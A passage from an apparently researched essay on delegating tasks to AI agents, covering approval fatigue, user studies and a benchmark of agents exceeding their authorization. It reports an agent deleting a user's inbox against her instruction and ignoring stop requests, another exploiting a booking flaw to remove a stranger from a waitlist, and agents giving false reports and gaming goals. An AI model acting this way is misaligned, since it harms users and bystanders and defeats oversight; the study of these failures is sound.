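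Anthropic also argues that rules requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It has a clear interest in this conclusion, because such rules would make its product slower and less attractive. Six months later, Anthropic published better evidence for its argument.

### What an approval is worth

Claude Code users approve 97% of the permission requests they receive, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This rate doesn't by itself show that they are careless, because if one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfectly careful user would still approve 99.9% of requests.

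A better test is to slip in a dangerous command and see who notices. A research company did this for Anthropic with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on programming tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Once in each session, the text of a permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

Fatigue seems to have played a part. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. However, the testers who got through 50 requests may have been those who clicked fastest all along, so the decline may overstate the effect of fatigue.

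The bank customer's daily hold was worthwhile because her reviews caught half of the hostile transfers. If she caught only 13.6% of them, her average loss would be

0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 86.4 + 1 = 10.07.

The customer would do better to delegate without reviewing transfers, at a cost of 9.75, and better still to move the money herself, at a cost of 9. Her reviews would have to catch at least 20% of hostile transfers to be worth her time, and at least 35% to make delegating as good as acting alone. She may well read transfers of her own money more carefully than a paid tester reads commands on someone else's project. But if she doesn't, reviewing makes her feel in control while costing her money. Similarly, letting people make slight adjustments can make them more willing to use a forecasting algorithm without making it safer.

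The company had a reason to publish a low figure, because it was announcing that automatic checks would replace these permission requests. It says the checks stopped 89% of the same commands. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, and human approval might have worked better with programmers protecting their own work.

Other figures in the announcement suggest that many real users don't value the requests either. 62% of users had at some point bypassed the permission system or told the agent to stop asking about typed system commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests turned off. About half of people who used Claude Code from the command line had written rules to approve certain commands in advance, and these rules were often broad enough to allow almost anything.

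Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic checks. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own settings, and those who kept manual approval may have been working on more delicate systems.

However, users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. A plan is about the user's goals, in words she can follow, and comes before the agent has done the work, while a command is one technical step among dozens. She may also reject a plan because she has thought of something better, which has little to do with danger.

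In Aghion and Tirole's terms, these users have formal authority over both plans and commands but exercise real authority mainly over plans. This can work well when an agent means well but misunderstands the task, because the mistake often shows in the plan. It works less well when the agent runs a bad command while carrying out a good plan. Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes important changes to systems that a business depends on. A person who reviews three actions a week is probably more alert than one who reviews fifty in an afternoon.

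### Whether people hold back on risky tasks

Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating or Doing?*, tested whether people delegate harmless operations and do dangerous ones themselves. The 73 participants, all undergraduates, each did 16 tasks that involved reading, creating, updating or deleting records on a website for managing posts and users. Twenty-three students had no assistant. Another 25 could do each task themselves or ask an AI assistant to do it, and the last 25 had the same choice but were told to rely on the assistant as much as possible.

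The students with an assistant did not avoid using it for deletions. They sent it an average of 0.39 messages per task for reading, 0.39 for deleting, 0.35 for creating and 0.25 for updating. The differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.086).

Dizon and colleagues call this result inconclusive, partly because counting messages is a crude way to measure delegation. A student who took several messages to carefully tell the assistant which record to delete would count as relying on it more than one who delegated the deletion in a single line. Deleting a record also carried no real risk, because the website existed only for the experiment and students lost nothing of their own if the wrong post disappeared.

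The differences between people were much clearer, accounting for about half of the variation in how much students used the assistant. Some hardly used it even when told to rely on it. Dizon and colleagues suspect that these differences reflect a general readiness to trust machines, similar to the readiness to trust in Mayer and colleagues' model. But they didn't measure trust, and a wish to stay in control or a dislike of typing could explain the differences equally well.

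The assistant did not save time either. All three groups averaged between 47 and 52 seconds per task, with no significant difference, although students told to rely on the assistant clicked less. Students had so little to gain from delegating that habit may have mattered more than it would in an hour-long task.

The students who used OpenClaw were more sensitive to what the agent was doing, and trusted it least after it emailed a professor. All 20 objected that it had sent the email without checking with them, and 18 wanted a preview. Pochampally and colleagues conclude that the students' regret came from the agent going beyond what they had authorized, not from wrong output.

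The ratings support only part of this conclusion. Students also rated the email the least successful of the five tasks, at 3.70 out of 5, while the others scored at least 4.30. Some may have disliked what the email said, and others may have marked it down because it had already been sent.

The agent also probably didn't exceed its authority when it sent the email. The task was to have it draft and send one, and a student admitted telling it to send the message once it was written, but still thought it should have waited for a review in case there was something to add or leave out. By the definition used here, that student had authorized the email and then wanted another chance to decide. Users can therefore feel that an agent overstepped even when it followed their instructions exactly.

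The scheduling task is a clearer example of an action nobody requested. OpenClaw saved a file to the student's folder without mentioning it, which surprised eight of the 20, though they found the schedule itself useful.

These students wanted the agent to ask for their approval, while Claude Code's users approve 97% of such requests. The two findings are compatible. A student can read a single email to a professor in a minute, and she knows better than the agent what she wants to say. A programmer may have to approve dozens of commands a day, nearly all of them harmless. The students also judged only one email in a study session, and might have paid less attention after a month of approving them. Pochampally and colleagues recommend letting users set different rules for different actions, so that an agent always asks before it sends an email but never before it searches files. This would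 reduce the number of requests if people bother to set the rules.

Businesses that build agents on Anthropic's models may already limit the riskiest actions. In a sample of nearly a million actions by such agents, Anthropic estimated that 80% came from agents with some safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and that only 0.8% were irreversible. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, perhaps because a person can't approve hundreds of steps.

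Claude made these estimates from limited context and tended to overestimate human involvement. Close to half of the actions were in software engineering, where restoring an earlier version is often easy. Even at a rate of 0.8%, an agent that took 500 actions a day would take four irreversible ones.

### After something goes wrong

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) looked for users' complaints about their agents in 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities about AI. It found 6,623 descriptions of an agent carrying out a task in a way its user hadn't expected or wanted, and sorted them into 23 types and seven groups. The group names in this table are simplified.

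| Kind of failure | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Poor use of time or resources | Keeps running without making progress | 29.0% |
| Ignoring instructions or plans | Departs from a plan the user approved | 26.8% |
| False reports | Claims to have done something it didn't do | 17.3% |
| Misjudging its authority | Takes on work outside the task | 15.7% |
| Poor social judgment | Agrees with the user against the evidence | 6.8% |
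| Exposing information | Reveals customers' names | 2.5% |
| Gaming the goal | Marks complaints as resolved before they are | 1.9% |

The table is weak evidence of how often agents fail. Only about 3% of the posts described a failure, but people post about whatever annoys or amuses them, and nobody counted the tasks that went well. Mittal and colleagues also left out cases where the agent simply lacked the ability to do the job, so we can't tell from the figures whether poor capability or poor conduct causes more trouble. Most of the posts came from communities centered on programming or on running AI models at home.

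False reports undermine other controls. A customer who reads her agent's summary each evening won't notice a missed payment if the agent reported making it. Misjudged authority also includes asking for permission unnecessarily, though users complained about this much less often than about agents that acted without asking.

In July and August 2026, Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 people who used agents regularly. Each read about five types of failure and said whether they had experienced them, how serious they were and how easy they would be to notice. The types people considered most serious, such as an agent bypassing a security control, were generally those they thought hardest to notice. Only one of the 14 people asked about exposed information had experienced it, as far as they knew. Because such failures are hard to notice, a user's own experience may make an agent seem safer than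 it is.

On a five-point scale, people who had experienced a failure rated it about 0.6 points less severe than people who found it plausible but had only read about it, and were about 0.9 points more willing to delegate again. Mittal and colleagues connect this with research on risky choices, in which people give a risk more weight when they read a description of it than when they learn about it from experience.

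Less interesting explanations are also possible. The people who had experienced a failure may have had a milder one than the failure in the written scenario. The survey also recruited regular users, so anyone who had stopped using agents after a disaster was unlikely to take part. We therefore can't tell from the result whether a first bad experience makes new users more relaxed or drives them away.

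People also have trouble recalling how agents have failed them. Mittal and colleagues asked participants to describe a time when an agent had let them down, before showing them any examples, and only about half described a specific failure of the kind being studied. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology, although 13 of the 16 people later asked about it had experienced it. A poll that asks people what has gone wrong with their agents will probably miss many failures.

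Most people had some idea of what they would do differently. Among those who had experienced the failure in question, the most common longer-term remedy was changing the agent's instructions (36% of the changes they described). People were more inclined to restrict an agent's permissions when it had overstepped its authority, and they tended to check its work by hand when it had misreported what it did. One participant, whose agent had changed more than it was asked to, discarded the work, redid it, and now looks at the actual changes instead of trusting the agent's summary. That participant still rated the failure as only slightly serious and was fairly likely to delegate again.

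People who had only imagined a failure were more likely to suggest changing permissions, while those who had experienced one more often suggested new instructions and more checking. Rewording an instruction takes a minute and doesn't stop the agent from doing anything useful. But a new instruction works only if the agent follows it, and ignoring an explicit instruction was the second most common of the 23 failures that people reported on Reddit.

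## Cases in which agents exceeded their authority

Reddit users' most common complaints about agents included that they ignored explicit instructions. In February 2026, an agent ignored an explicit instruction from Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, who studies how to make AI systems do what people want. Her post about it had close to 10 million views within two weeks, according to Fortune (2026).

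### A deleted inbox

OpenClaw had behaved well for weeks on Yue's small test inbox. She then asked it to look through her real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but told it "don't action until I tell you to", according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*.

The real inbox was much bigger. A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, and the emails used up the space. The software then replaced the earlier conversation with a summary, a step called compaction, so that the agent could continue. According to Yue, the summary left out her instruction to wait.

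The agent began deleting and archiving emails in bulk. Yue told it to stop twice, in different words, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. The agent carried on until she ran to its host computer and shut down its processes. It later put the number of emails at "hundreds", but Goldman (2026) wrote that it had deleted the whole inbox, in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*.

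When Yue asked whether it remembered her instruction, the agent replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." It apologized, promised not to do it again, and said it had saved a rule to get her approval before any bulk operation. But her question had repeated the instruction, so the reply is poor evidence that the agent still had the instruction while it was deleting. The saved rule offers more protection than the promise, because OpenClaw keeps it in a file that survives compaction.

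### Memory, motive and the missing stop

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested whether losing an instruction in this way could produce such deletions. They asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, to suggest deletions from an inbox but not to act until told. It deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, a scripted message told it to continue but did not approve any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 of them.

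The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of these (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). When Wang and colleagues repeated the instruction right after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. Losing the instruction therefore explains most of the deletions, but not all. In one session, the summary also changed the task to deleting promotional and spam emails, which may have encouraged the agent to go ahead.

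These results also suggest why weeks of testing on a small inbox misled Yue about how the agent would handle a large one. The small inbox didn't fill the available space, so the agent never had to summarize her instructions. In a broader set of tests, Wang and colleagues found that summaries kept about 90% of such instructions in short tool-using sessions, but fewer as sessions grew longer, with an average of 17% across their main tests.

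Compaction seems to lose the limits on an agent's work more easily than its goals. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found that summaries of real sessions with programming agents dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent can reread unfinished work in its files, but a rule stated only in the conversation is lost if the summary omits it. In separate tests, more frequent compaction barely changed the scores of the two models with the most space, so a user who judges an agent by its results may not notice that it has lost her rules.

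Nothing suggests that the agent was pursuing a rival aim. Nobody gained from the deletions, and deleting emails was close to what Yue had asked it to plan. She had removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in its settings but thought she might have missed one, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Still, the agent could have asked when it no longer knew whether it was allowed to delete anything. A tendency to act when in doubt is a mild form of misalignment, even if nobody benefits from it.

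Controllability was a separate failure, because the agent kept going after Yue withdrew its permission. Elaine Duffus feared the same might happen to bank customers. OpenClaw did have a way to stop the agent remotely. Commenters told Yue that the plain message "stop" was built in, but she evidently didn't know the right wording. According to release notes from OpenClaw (2026), a version numbered for the day after her post added more phrases, including "please stop" and "do not do that". Each phrase still works only if it is the entire message, and someone watching her emails disappear is likely to type more.

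### Whether an agent without intent can betray

One answer is that Yue had an accident and was not betrayed. A person who betrays someone knows what she was trusted to do and does something else, whereas this agent had apparently lost the instruction. Ferrario (2025) notes that philosophers have converged on the idea that trust is reliance plus some extra factor. If that factor is goodwill or moral responsibility, people can rely on software but cannot trust it, and it cannot betray them. Talk of betrayal could also shift blame from the software's designers to the software.

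The other answer is that betrayal depends on what the delegator entrusted, not on what went on inside the agent. Yue gave the agent an explicit order, and she gave it access to her real inbox because it had followed the same order for weeks. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) argue in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* that trust in AI involves morality as well as performance. If so, a user may see a broken instruction as a wrong done to her as well as a malfunction, especially when the agent says it "violated" her rule.

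*Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished being betrayed from being let down, and both from being merely disappointed, although most later writers ignored the difference. Being let down, which falls between the other two, seems to fit Yue's case best. She had more reason to complain than someone whose computer crashed, but nobody had turned against her. If a company advertised an agent that always asks first while knowing that long sessions could erase the rule, its customers could fairly say that the company had betrayed them.

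Yue blamed herself, calling it a "rookie mistake" that came from overconfidence. Her reaction fits the experimental evidence that people show little betrayal aversion towards algorithms, although, as someone who works on AI safety, she may be unusually forgiving of software.

### A place in a gym class

In August 2026 the Australian Broadcasting Corporation reported that a man named Andrew, who works in the AI industry, had asked OpenClaw, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude, to get him into a popular gym class. The agent used a weakness in the gym's booking software to book him in months further ahead than the gym allowed.

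Andrew then asked the agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for another class. The agent removed the person at the top of the list, which moved Andrew from fourth place to third, according to Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*. He told it to undo this, but it couldn't. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* reports that the agent apologized and said it should have been more careful. Andrew then had it draft an email warning the software's supplier.

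The agent served its user in a narrow sense by moving him up one place, but it did so by removing a stranger, who had delegated nothing, from the top place. The user had not authorized it to remove anyone, and he tried to reverse the change as soon as he heard about it. Australia's cyber security agency, ASD (2026), calls this kind of behavior specification gaming, in which an agent technically achieves an objective in a way that conflicts with the user's intention.

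A less capable agent might have missed the weakness and told Andrew that the class was full, so low capability was not the problem. A better stop button would not have helped, because the agent removed the person in a single step and reported it afterwards. A preview could have prevented the harm if Andrew had read it. In Yue's case, a working stop would have saved many of the emails, since the agent was deleting them while she watched.

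Clearer instructions might have helped Andrew, but he would have had to think of the problem beforehand. Engadget asks whether he should have requested a class "without hacking anything or kicking anyone off of a waiting list". A human assistant would take those limits for granted. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) found the same pattern in dozens of AI breaches, where agents improvised ways to reach the goals people had set. People who give an agent authority therefore rely heavily on limits they haven't stated.

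It is also unclear whom the law would hold responsible. Three offences in Australia's Criminal Code cover this kind of conduct, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation*, but all require proof that a person knew the access or change was unauthorized. Andrew apparently learned of it only afterwards, and nobody has reported any charges.

### Overstepping in controlled tests

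Researchers at Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon and the University of North Carolina have turned cases like these into tests. For *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, October 2026), they collected 44 documented cases in which an agent went beyond its user's instruction.

In each case, an "authorization contract" defines the agent's authority by listing the user's instruction, what counts as completing the task, and which actions are outside the assignment. For the gym case, the forbidden actions might include cancelling another member's place. An agent exceeds its authority if it takes any forbidden action, whether or not this does further harm. The test environment leaves these actions possible because being able to do something doesn't count as permission.

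From the 44 cases, Zhang and colleagues built 286 tasks in ten areas, including travel, finance and healthcare. Each task puts pressure on the agent to exceed its authority. In 168 tasks the pressure is ordinary, such as a vague instruction or a tempting shortcut, and in the other 118 it comes from malicious text planted in the agent's surroundings. They ran each task with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort and in three software frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs.

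Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the runs.

| Model | Exceeded its authority | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15.4% | 95.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.9% | 95.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19.6% | 83.1% |
| GLM 5.3 | 23.7% | 94.8% |

The rate at which agents exceeded their authority ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, reasoning effort and framework. Combinations that completed more tasks were no better at staying within their authority. More reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort), but it lowered the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol and raised it for Claude Sonnet 5.

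In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressure (23.5%) than under malicious pressure (17.6%). Developers may have trained models to resist attacks more than to respect unstated limits. Over a third of all oversteps occurred in tasks where the forbidden action did no direct harm to safety or privacy. Users may object to these too, as the students did when OpenClaw emailed a professor without showing them a preview.

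Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. However, the user was simulated and instructed to refuse every forbidden action. Anthropic's paid testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, so asking might protect real users less. Agents may also have asked more often in tasks where the limits were easier to see.

Zhang and colleagues built every test task from a known failure and added pressure to overstep, so the 19.2% rate of overstepping they found is weak evidence of how often agents exceed their authority in ordinary use. Their results therefore don't support their claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one. The true rate could be far lower. The tests could also miss some failures, because the researchers checked only for the listed actions and limited each run to about five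 minutes.

They also ran 30 of the tasks three times with every combination. If each run had an independent 19.2% chance of an overstep, about 47% of the agent-task pairs would have had at least one overstep in three attempts, but only 24.3% did. Some agents therefore seem to overstep repeatedly on the same tasks. If an agent has paid a customer's water bill correctly three times, she has some reason to trust it with the fourth bill, but less reason to trust it with her inbox.

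### What a famous case does to felt risk

Yue's case shows that an agent can follow an instruction for weeks and then break it, and the sequence of events shows where a control could have helped. But neither her case nor Andrew's shows how often such failures happen. Suppose ten million people each give an agent ten tasks a day, and one task in a hundred million goes badly wrong. Newspapers could report a new disaster every day, even though the average user would experience one only about every 27,000 years. The news might look the same if one task in a thousand went wrong but hardly anyone reported it.

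Collections of cases don't solve this problem. The AI Incident Database (2026), for example, depends on what people publish and what editors add. Its entry on Yue's case dates from almost four months after the event and lists only one report, even though news outlets around the world had covered the case.

A vivid case may still make people more afraid of agents in general. In the experiments behind *The AI Double Standard* (2024), people who read about one AI behaving immorally also judged other AIs more harshly. When the wrongdoer had a name and people judged AIs or humans in general, this effect appeared only for AIs. A bank customer who reads about Yue might therefore trust her own agent less, even if it comes from another company, cannot delete anything and is no riskier than before.

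Stefano Puntoni, a marketing professor at Wharton, told The Indian Express that he expects reluctance to ease as people build "calibrated trust" by using agents. He compares this to people who doubt self-driving taxis until they ride in one. But Yue's weeks of experience with her agent made her overconfident. Experience improves calibration only if it includes the conditions in which the agent might fail.

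Publicity can also lower actual risk while raising felt risk. While millions of people were reading about an agent that wouldn't stop, OpenClaw added more stop phrases, which made its agents slightly easier to stop. Yue's post may or may not have prompted the change.
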